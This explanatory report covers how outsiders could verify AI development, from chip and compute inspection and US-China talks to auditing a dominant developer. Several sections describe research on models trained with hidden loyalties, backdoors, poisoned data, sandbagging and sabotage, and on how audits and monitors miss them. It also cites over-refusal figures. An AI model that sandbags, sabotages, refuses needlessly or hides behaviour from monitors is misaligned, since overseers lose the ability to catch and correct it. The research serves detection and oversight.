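2. The resulting models obey the rules, for example by passing a safety test.
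3. Known data centres did no large undeclared work.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared data centre.

An inspection system is only about as good as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose the easiest way to avoid detection. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation on each of the first three checks but only a 20% chance on the fourth, the search for secret data centres, a cheat will build a secret data centre. With the payoffs in the first table, a 20% risk of being caught would not be enough to deter A from cheating.

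Baker and colleagues describe six methods that could each, in principle, cover all four checks.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Which code and data the chips used | Early versions exist, but new designs would take years to spread | Researchers have often broken such features |
| Taps on the connections between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Needs development | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
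| Power meters and other sensors, plus reruns of sample computations | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing power | Needs development | Small violations could hide in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Anything staff know | Could start soon | Staff may lie convincingly |
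| National intelligence | Secret sites and projects | Already in use | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

One way to verify a training run is to rerun samples of it. The developer saves its progress at many points during the run, and inspectors pick some stretches at random and repeat the computation on their own chips. If the developer had faked a tenth of the run, 20 random stretches would include at least one fake 88% of the time. But a developer might design data that makes a fake stretch look real, so Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further tests.

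Harack and colleagues propose a way to examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Equipment in the developer's data centre turns each piece of data into a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, which can later be used to check the data without revealing it. The developer then sends the data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected. Computers there confirm that the data matches the code and run the inspectors' secret tests, and only the results leave the building.

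Some leading chips already have features that could produce such codes. Harack and colleagues think these might allow verification to start quickly, but Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to defeat them, since individual researchers on low budgets have broken the security of chips from large companies. If a flaw is in the chip itself, the only remedy may be to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, about the number of data-centre chips the company shipped in 2023, would cost $120bn at $30,000 each.

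Separate devices attached to existing chips avoid much of this cost. Harack and colleagues suggest that engineers might design, build and install them within several months, while new features inside chips would take several years. But inspectors might need one device per chip, and so millions of devices, to keep margins of error small. Researchers also have little money to develop the technology. Baker and colleagues found that one leading family of designs received $4.1m in grants in 2024, about the price of 137 H100 chips, and that a further $2m to $10m was announced in 2025 for a broader group.

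Neither team thinks states could reliably verify rules on data-centre computing today. Harack and colleagues expect they could after about five years of serious effort, possibly sooner. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armies will not let rivals inspect them. Countries could already check an agreement to pool money or chips for a shared project, because members would see how the project used their contributions.

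Verification methods that rely on people are the quickest to set up, but they will weaken as AI takes over research. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94%. With a team of 20, it would be 18%. Both figures are too high, because a developer planning to cheat would pick loyal staff and watch them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train the AI systems that do their engineering to report violations as well, though people could remove that training.

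Counting chips will also catch less over time. The lowest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues collected for leading companies is that software efficiency triples every year. At that rate, a training run that needs 9,000 chips today would need 1,000 in two years. Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors can't hold a given capability back forever. They think inspectors could instead monitor the frontier, so that defenders have time to prepare before new capabilities spread.

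Checks between companies in one country should be much easier than checks between hostile states. In the hardest case that Baker and colleagues consider, a government could order its chipmakers, cloud providers and AI developers to deceive the inspectors together. An auditor comparing two American companies could probably trust the counters that Nvidia builds into its chips and the records of a cloud provider outside the deal. A contract or law would still have to oblige the companies to let the auditor in.

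### Iraq's undeclared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, has spent decades on a similar problem. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the agency's inspections. Before 1991, inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, mostly at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and reported nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers.

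The agency had done roughly what its rules required, which was to confirm that declared material stayed where it belonged. In the terms of Baker and colleagues, it did well at checking declared activity but failed at searching for undeclared activity. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places, demand more information and take environmental samples, though countries can still decline to sign it.

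Better rules have not removed the need for intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. A neutral AI inspectorate would probably rely on the same agencies, which belong to the rivals whose promises it was checking. Each agency could pass on damaging evidence about the other side and withhold evidence about its own government.

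*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the IAEA's methods with possible AI checks one by one. Some differences favour AI inspectors. For example, only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow them from the factory, while uranium ore is available in many countries. But enriched uranium leaves traces that a swab can pick up months later, whereas a secret training run may leave only a file that its owner can copy, move or delete.

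Satellites can spot a large new data centre and its power lines, but a state could hide its chips underground, inside another kind of facility or across many small buildings. For this reason, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement. Tracking each chip from the factory would work better, but inspectors would first have to find the millions already sold.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

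Rivals can also check each other directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published some results that were favorable to the other's models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused far less often but gave more wrong answers. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better in many simulated situations, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with dangerous requests.

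The exercise fits the idea of checking conduct without revealing strength, because the tests mostly measured how the models behaved, not how capable they were. But neither company examined the other's training data or unreleased models, so neither could have found a problem in a system that its rival used only internally. Both also had an interest in showing that the industry could police itself, which may have softened how they described their findings.

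The exercise was useful because the companies were close rivals. Each had researchers who understood models like the other's, comparable models to judge the results against, and a commercial reason to look for faults. A dominant developer could still invite weaker companies to test its products, but they would lack comparable models and might hesitate to criticise a company whose AI they needed.

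### Where coordination stands

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger thezvi later gave the number as 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The letter describes the payoff problem almost exactly. It argues that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier to sign. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and slightly vague.

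The US government can already slow American developers. Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised similar concerns. But export controls don't stop a developer in another country, which is why the letter asked for an international effort.

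In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, which the Indian news agency ANI summarised as embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

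A company can admit evaluators without falling far behind, so it can take the first step even if its rivals don't, but the other two steps require its rivals to take them too. American companies that agreed to hold back their products might also break competition law, so they would probably need the government's permission. Evaluators inside several companies could make the second step easier if they could assure each company that the others were keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing anything else they had seen.

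The third step depends mostly on the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to meet again by November. They also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both texts.

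In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sharing test methods would help each country examine its own models, but it wouldn't let either confirm what the other had built. The incident channel has a similar limit, since each government decides what to report.

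Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Harack and colleagues consider military AI the hardest area to verify, so this agreement, the leaders' most specific promise, is among the hardest to check.

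Neither government has announced a limit on AI development that inspectors could verify, and chips remain a source of conflict. Three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-linked newspaper. Chip sales may nonetheless give verification its first practical use. Baker and colleagues suggest that if inspectors could confirm how buyers used exported chips, Washington could replace some of its blanket bans and American companies could sell more. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

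## What would have to be verified in a dominant developer

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each could compare the results with those of its own models. Nobody could make a similar comparison for a system years ahead of every other developer's. Suppose such a system solved 60% of a set of hacking problems. If a rival's system of similar strength had solved 90%, evaluators would suspect that the first was underperforming on purpose, or that they had tested it badly. Without a similar system, 60% would be the highest score anyone had seen, and the score alone would not raise either suspicion.

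Customers would also have no comparable supplier to switch to, so outsiders would need to find serious flaws before a hospital or an army began to rely on the model.

Reviewers might also need the developer's AI to do the review. If AI agents wrote most of the developer's code and ran most of its experiments, people could read only a tiny part of the records. Cotra's worry about needing Claude to protect ourselves from Claude would then apply to the reviewers.

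A dominant developer would have to support claims about four things:

1. what its best internal model can do
2. who may use that model
3. whose instructions the model obeys
4. whether the safeguards it has promised actually operate

Good evidence for one claim may not support another. For example, tests could establish how well a model breaks into computers without showing which employees can instruct it to do so.

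### Levels of assurance and access

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how far a reader can rely on an audit.

| Level | Length of the work | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Undeclared models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
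| 2 | Months | Some of the models' internals, samples of logs and training data, records of how the company divides its computing power, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, undeclared training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1m or more |
| 3 | Several years | All models and their internals, all decisions and staff, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
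| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, unannounced visits and several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if large investments began soon.

Levels 1 and 2 would not be enough for a dominant developer, because auditors at both levels assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The main obstacles to reaching higher levels are that some of the technology does not exist yet and that the company has to let auditors look at everything. Money is a smaller obstacle, since even $5m a year would be about a hundredth of 1% of the revenue that Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic to earn in 2026.

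*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades only how much access evaluators have when they test one model for dangerous abilities. At access level 1, they can question the model, read its written reasoning and use a version without safety training. At level 2, they can also retrain it on their own examples and see how likely it was to choose each word. At level 3, they can examine everything inside the model, and they also get the company's full internal test reports and its rules on which employees may use the system.

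All three levels give evaluators at least 20 working days, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most tests. But Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried level 3 on a closed commercial model.

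An audit can provide little assurance even when the evaluator has deep access to a model. The evaluator might examine every weight in it without learning that the company's researchers use a stronger model every day.

### What the best internal model can do

The best evidence for this claim would come from outsiders testing the developer's strongest model. They would need a version without safety training or filters, because a model that refuses to write a computer virus may still be able to write one.

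Tests can prove that a model is able to do a task, but not that it is unable, because the testers may have failed to get it to. A company that wants to show that its model can't do something therefore has to show that skilled people tried hard to make the model do it. Retraining the model on examples of the task helps, because it can bring out abilities that questions alone don't. Retraining takes access level 2 and more than a week.

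Models may also underperform deliberately. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which auditors who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that did. A rival's model would be the natural comparison. Without one, evaluators could test the developer's older models and, if the newest fell below their trend on hacking but not on mathematics, ask why. That would work only if the older models had not underperformed deliberately too.

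Evaluators also have to know that the answers come from the model they asked to test. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied a version of this problem on 1,500 small models that sort inputs into two classes. A dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question, and a detector had to spot the swap. The detector's score was how often it rated a false answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so random guessing would score 50%.

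A detector that saw only the final answers scored 50%, however much data it had. Adding the model's internal calculations, layer by layer, raised the average to about 69%. Real language models are vastly larger, so the figure won't apply to them, but the reason for the pattern probably will. A developer can easily fake one answer but would find it much harder to fake all the calculations behind it.

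### Models nobody declared

Even perfect tests would not be enough if the developer kept its best model out of them, a problem Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. A developer runs many systems, including research models, unfinished versions and copies for particular customers, so an audit can assess the flagship product correctly and still miss a more dangerous system. Nuclear inspectors made the same mistake when they checked only the sites Iraq had declared.

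Current rules do little to help outsiders verify what a developer does with its models internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use does not attract customers, critics and regulators as a public release does, and that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that companies should publish more about the models they use internally, such as how independently they act and how closely people watch them, so that outsiders can judge how bad an accident might be. This would help if the developer were honest, but a dishonest developer would leave the model out of its disclosures.

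A stronger method is compute accounting, which means tracking what all of a company's chips were doing. When a developer owns a million chips and auditors can account for 97% of their working time, the missing 3% equals 30,000 chips running all year. That time may have gone to harmless maintenance or a secret project. If training a leading model takes 300,000 chips running for a year, the gap is too small to hide one. But if better software cut the compute needed to a tenth, an equally good model would fit inside the gap. Auditors of a fast-moving developer would therefore have to keep accounting for more of the chips' time to provide the same assurance.

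Counting chips also works much better for finding new models than for finding altered copies of old ones, because an engineer can remove a model's safety training, or add a secret loyalty, with a tiny fraction of the computing power that trained it. Brundage and colleagues expect level 3 audits to catch large undeclared training runs, but they expect only level 4 audits to catch small ones.

### Who may use the model

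To verify who controls the best model, auditors would need to know which version each person could use, what powers it had, and how many copies that person could run. A list of authorised employees would not prove much, because staff can do things with an internal model that customers can't, such as rewriting its standing instructions, connecting it to other tools and setting it to direct other AI systems.

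Some of the evidence would come from the company's access rules, which Charnock and colleagues include only at their highest level, and some from login records, which they don't include at any level. Auditors could also check how the company divided its computing power. If a chief executive secretly used a tenth of the company's chips to plan a seizure of power, he might delete the conversations, but the chips would still have been in use and unavailable to some other project. Interviews could then reveal who had lost their share and what reason they were given.

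A dominant developer's records may be wrong because the people with the most to hide control them. At assurance level 4, auditors would rely on tamper-evident logs, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous one, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. Auditors can't use such a log to find a conversation the system never recorded, or to learn that a loyal engineer typed a request on his boss's behalf.

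In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. That rule would avoid much of this problem, because it would matter less which employees could use the model, and inspectors would have a tool as strong as the system they were inspecting.

A developer could obey that rule and still defeat its purpose. Suppose an AI worker costs $2 an hour to run and the developer charges customers $2,000. An inspectorate that needed 10,000 hours of work would pay $20m for something that cost the developer $20,000. The developer could also charge $2 but run customers' copies at a hundredth of the speed its own staff get, so that a day's work took more than three months.

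Telecoms regulators faced this difficulty when they made former monopolies open their networks to competitors. They had to regulate the price and quality of access as well as order it. An AI rule would similarly need to cap the price at some multiple of the developer's costs and guarantee customers the same speed as staff. Cotra wants a third party to verify compliance, and that party would need to see the company's costs, its internal traffic and the exact model version its employees use.

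The timing of sales also matters. If research ran at ten times its normal speed, a developer that used each model for a month before selling it would stay ten months of ordinary progress ahead of its customers. The developer would also still own the chips, and if it sold 5% of its capacity and kept the rest, it could run 19 copies of the model for every one its customers ran.

The hardest case is a model too dangerous to sell to everyone. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, and a rule forcing it to sell the model to anyone would have given those abilities to criminals as well as inspectors. The rule could instead require sale to approved buyers, such as government institutes, auditors and firms that repair widely used software. Davidson and colleagues recommend something close to this for dangerous abilities, but whoever chose the approved buyers would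 gain power from that choice.

### Whose instructions the model obeys

The third claim is the hardest to check, because a model with a secret loyalty would behave normally almost all the time. Auditors can question the model, examine its internal workings, read its training data or trace how the company trained it. Experiments since 2025 have compared some of these methods by hiding something in a model and asking people or AI systems to find it.

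Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Developers often train models with automated graders that score their answers, and these graders can have odd preferences. Marks and colleagues gave their model invented documents describing 52 such preferences, including a liking for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy these preferences and to conceal that this was its aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model and described how it worked in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

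Three of the four teams that searched for the secret found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

The result is good evidence that deep access helps, but the auditors' task was easier in one respect because the training data contained documents that openly described the graders' preferences. Someone planting a loyalty to himself would try to avoid leaving such obvious evidence. Marks and colleagues had exposed the secret in 1.2% of attempts with one indirect method of questioning and 11.4% with another, but both methods almost never worked on the rebuilt model.

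Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tried the idea on a larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing sources, or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run about what was wrong. A run counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

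With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read the model's internal workings did worse than the best questioning tools. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the model, averaging 51% for the easiest type of training and 22% for the hardest. An auditor of a real company would not know which type of training the model had received.

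These results seem to contradict those of Marks and colleagues, but the AI investigator in *AuditBench* never saw the training data. That data may have been what helped the successful teams most in 2025. Methods for reading a model's internals are also still new, and the AI often failed to use what the tools found.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, came closest to testing the danger that worries Cotra. They trained models to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that should not have.

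Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning the models. Even when the auditor knew which circumstances would trigger the loyalty, none of the methods detected it unless the auditor also knew which politician it served. With that knowledge, the best method worked in 17% of attempts, though the models were small and each experimental condition had only 30 attempts. Auditors of a dominant developer would at least have some names to try, starting with the chief executive and the head of state.

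Searching the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples for suspicious content, and it picked out examples that taught the loyalty even when they were a small part of the data, though it became less precise as their share fell from 12.5% to about 3%.

The share of poisoned documents could be far lower in a leading model's training data. Lamerton and Roger cite research in which around 250 documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models with up to 13 billion parameters. If those 250 were hidden among a billion documents, an auditor who read a million at random would have a 22% chance of finding any of them. She would have to search all the data, which means using AI, and be sure that the company had given her all of it.

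Auditors might hope for a lie detector instead. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors for four language models, using records of each model lying or telling the truth. A detector trained on 100 examples with access to the model's last internal layer did slightly better than one trained on 3,000 examples with no internal access. Access to deeper layers added almost nothing.

This suggests that a company could give auditors most of the benefit by showing them only a small part of the model's internals. But the detectors were poor at catching new kinds of lie, where their score fell from 99% to 67%, measured on the same scale as the detector of swapped answers. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would face this harder case, because she has no examples of that model lying about that loyalty.

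*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out a limit that all these experiments share. The researchers planted each behaviour with brief, narrow training, which may have made it easier to spot because narrow training leaves recognisable traces. It is unclear whether the same tools would find behaviour that had developed on its own.

Apollo Research proposes examining a model's training as it happens. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo expects signs of scheming to appear partway through training and then disappear before the company tests the finished model. Assessors would test unfinished versions, read the training data, and review how the company responded to warning signs. Apollo has tested unfinished versions of a variant of OpenAI's o3 model. In one scenario, an early version sided with its automated grader against its developer's wishes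 40% of the time, and a later one did so 87% of the time. To check for a loyalty that one generation of AI passes to the next, auditors would need to examine several generations in this way.

### A model that obeys the law

Cotra's second proposal is to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise.

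The rule would give auditors a public standard. They could pose as executives, give the model thousands of illegal orders and count how many it followed. The law covers ordinary crimes such as fraud and break-ins fairly well, so a model that passed would be less useful for committing them.

A law-abiding model would be a weaker defence against someone who seized power by legal means. Suppose a chief executive asks the model to plan a campaign to repeal the audit rules, buy several news outlets and hire away the regulator's best staff. Each step may be lawful, and if so the model would help him. Stopping him would take either new laws or a model with limits beyond the law, and somebody would have to set those limits.

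Orders whose legality is disputed are even harder. Suppose a president tells a police AI to track a list of journalists and supplies a secret legal opinion that this is lawful. The AI cannot know whether a court would agree. If it obeys until a judge rules, the journalists may already be in prison by then, but if it refuses until then, it may also refuse a lawful and urgent order during an attack. The company could write down in advance which orders need a judge's approval, and auditors could test whether the AI waits for approval on those orders.

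A model sold around the world also raises the question of whose law it should obey, since some countries require people to report dissidents. One answer is for the developer to publish a short list of acts that the model will refuse everywhere. Auditors could check that the model follows the list, though some governments would refuse to buy such a model.

Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that tests with fake orders would still miss a secret exception for one person. Controls on training therefore matter more than the tests. For example, two separate teams might have to approve every change to the training data, and the company might keep a sealed record of what they approved. Auditors could compare that record with the data used in training. Creating a secret loyalty would then take a conspiracy of several people rather than one engineer, at least until AI systems replaced the teams.

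### Whether promised safeguards operate

A safeguard can exist on paper and work in a demonstration, yet be switched off in actual use. Brundage and colleagues call one cause configuration drift. A company may change a filter's threshold, connect a new tool or send some users to a different model, and any of these changes can make last month's audit misleading. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model may refuse a dangerous request in one conversation but help with it when it is split into small tasks that each look harmless.

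Auditors would have to attack the safeguards and then confirm that the version they attacked was the one in use. Some of this already happens. OpenAI and Anthropic have let government institutes in Britain and the United States test several versions of their filters, and have told them about known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues would go further at access level 3 by giving evaluators the exact thresholds and letting them test each filter separately from the model.

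Internal rules need a different kind of check, because the question is whether people followed them. Suppose a company promises that a monitor watches every job its AI agents do, but the monitor is off for 2% of them. An auditor who examined 50 random jobs would have a 64% chance of finding at least one unmonitored job, and with 150 jobs the chance would be 95%. These odds hold only if she samples from a complete list of jobs. If the company left the unmonitored jobs off the list, she would find none, however many she examined.

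She could also test the alarm directly by having an agent attempt something forbidden, with permission from a few senior people, and timing how long the company took to notice. Brundage and colleagues include attacks on the monitoring equipment itself at level 4.

Even a developer that wants its safeguards to work may not know how well they do. Anthropic checks the environments in which it trains its models and monitors the training. MINT Research reports that Anthropic, in its risk update for Mythos Preview, said it had not measured how effective these checks were and that the checks had missed some problems until after training on them. An outsider with deep access could measure how often the checks failed, which would be more useful than another description of them.

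### Auditing an AI with its maker's AI

Developers already use their own AI to look for faults in their models. In 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described three AI agents that could investigate other models. One of the agents uncovered a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. Anthropic was using the agents to help audit Claude 4. A dominant developer could offer outsiders similar agents, which might be far better than anything else available.

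Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested how well such a system works on Anthropic's own models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human researcher working with an automated auditor correctly classified all five within two hours. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right once in 32 tries on average.

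The automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its summary and scores. It had noticed sabotage by the other two in individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The human found it by reading the most suspicious conversations. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, so the test was much easier than a search for a secret loyalty. Inspectors who borrowed a developer's AI would need the raw conversations as well as the AI's summary, and enough people to read them.

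A developer's auditing agent might also share the hidden loyalty it is looking for. Inspectors could test the agent by planting faults and checking whether it reports them. But an agent that could tell planted faults from real ones might report only the planted ones.

Inspectors could instead use a weaker AI that they had good reason to trust, such as an older model or one from another company. It would be most useful for work that doesn't require understanding the stronger system, such as searching training data, adding up computing records or comparing two versions of a file. In Lamerton and Roger's work, Claude Haiku 4.5 did fairly well at searching training data.

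However, Haiku 4.5 was newer and generally more capable than the Qwen and Llama models it examined. Inspectors of a dominant developer would have to examine models more capable than their own, and nobody has yet measured how quickly such methods fail when the target is much stronger than the investigator. A stronger system might also write harmful training data that the weaker one would classify as harmless.

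Hiring several audit teams would help if they worked in different ways, but teams that all used the developer's agent would share its blind spots. Brundage and colleagues therefore ask that the teams at level 4 share no dependencies, which would be hard to arrange if only one company made good tools. One team might use the developer's agent, another might use a weaker model, and a third might rely mostly on people and records.

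Outside testers also depend on the company because it usually runs the tests on its own computers, where it can see the questions. In August 2026 AVERI, the audit institute that Brundage leads, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without showing Google the questions. According to MINT Research, Google and AVERI both approved the software in advance. Google's model and AVERI's questions then went, encrypted, into a protected part of a computer where neither side could read the other's material. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

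The method added less than 5% to the computing needed, by one estimate, but the legal agreements and code reviews took a lot of work. AVERI also had to accept some Google software that it could not inspect, and it relied on Google's own services to verify the protected computer. The model was one of Google's smallest and ran on a single chip.

A private test of this kind would stop a dominant developer from training its model on the questions. The developer would also not have to hand over its weights, which would remove one excuse for refusing access. To find out whether the encrypted model was the developer's strongest, auditors would still need the accounts of its chips.

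## What outside reviewers have found inside Anthropic and OpenAI

No outsider has yet audited a leading developer at the levels of assurance that a dominant developer would need. METR probably came closest in 2026, when it spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's research. That speed-up largely determines whether a small lead could turn into dominance, and companies publish few of the figures that would help outsiders estimate it.

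### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and published it on 5 November. Its team was the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

thezvi quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. It includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks, model answers and the amount that AI agents spent on those tasks. METR also saw records of staff numbers, training compute, gains in efficiency, code written and spending on AI agents, as well as internal surveys and Anthropic's own analyses. It interviewed about 15 key staff. The two sides had agreed on the scope of the interviews beforehand, and it excluded particularly sensitive topics.

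METR called this access unprecedented, but it had limits. Anthropic refused a small number of requests, and METR described its flow of information as "relatively narrow", as The Indian Express reported. Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data and helped interpret it. METR believed they knew more about measuring the speed-up than anyone else at the company. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. METR's main calculation therefore used scores that Anthropic supplied.

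METR's review most resembles a level 2 audit on Brundage and colleagues' scale, with interviews and internal records but no search for deliberate deception. METR had good access for the question it was asking, which was how fast an apparently cooperative company was moving.

### How METR reached 1.9

Anthropic tracks its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the models' scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

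METR also made a broader judgement based on all the evidence it saw. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval doesn't account for the possibility that METR chose the wrong way to measure progress.

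METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1, which is almost none, to 2.9, depending on the method. The estimate is the ratio of the recent rate of progress to the earlier rate, so a change in either rate changes it. Suppose a company's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and have risen by 19 points a year since. The ratio is 1.9. If a different set of benchmarks put the earlier rate at 13.6 points, the ratio would fall to 1.4, even though the company's recent progress was the same.

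The earlier rate is especially doubtful for Anthropic. METR noted reasons to think that the company progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make its later progress look like a larger acceleration. Developers may also train their models too narrowly on the kinds of questions in benchmarks, which would inflate the recent rate.

Epoch AI had a similar problem with public data. Three of its four measures of AI progress had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. In the best fit, reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate.

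According to Lorica, METR's estimated ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The most likely reason is that Anthropic had been catching up. Its rivals either progressed faster than it did in the earlier period or have sped up less since, and either would lower the ratio.

The 1.9 ratio compares Anthropic's pace with its own past pace, and the 1.4 ratio does the same for the wider field. A company that was behind can speed up a lot without gaining any lead. It would begin to pull away only if it kept its faster pace after catching up, and outsiders cannot tell from a single ratio whether that has happened.

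### What the unreleased models added

According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect to find a substantial acceleration before the assessment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Both had good reason for doubt, because the released models were consistent with a sudden jump at Anthropic's Mythos followed by a return to the old pace.

An invented example shows why a single jump is hard to interpret. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year, and six months into the new period it has gained 10 points instead of the expected five. It may have found one trick worth five points, or it may have permanently doubled its pace. Both explanations fit the six-month score equally well, but after twelve months the first predicts a total gain of 15 points and the second predicts 20, so scores from later models can distinguish them.

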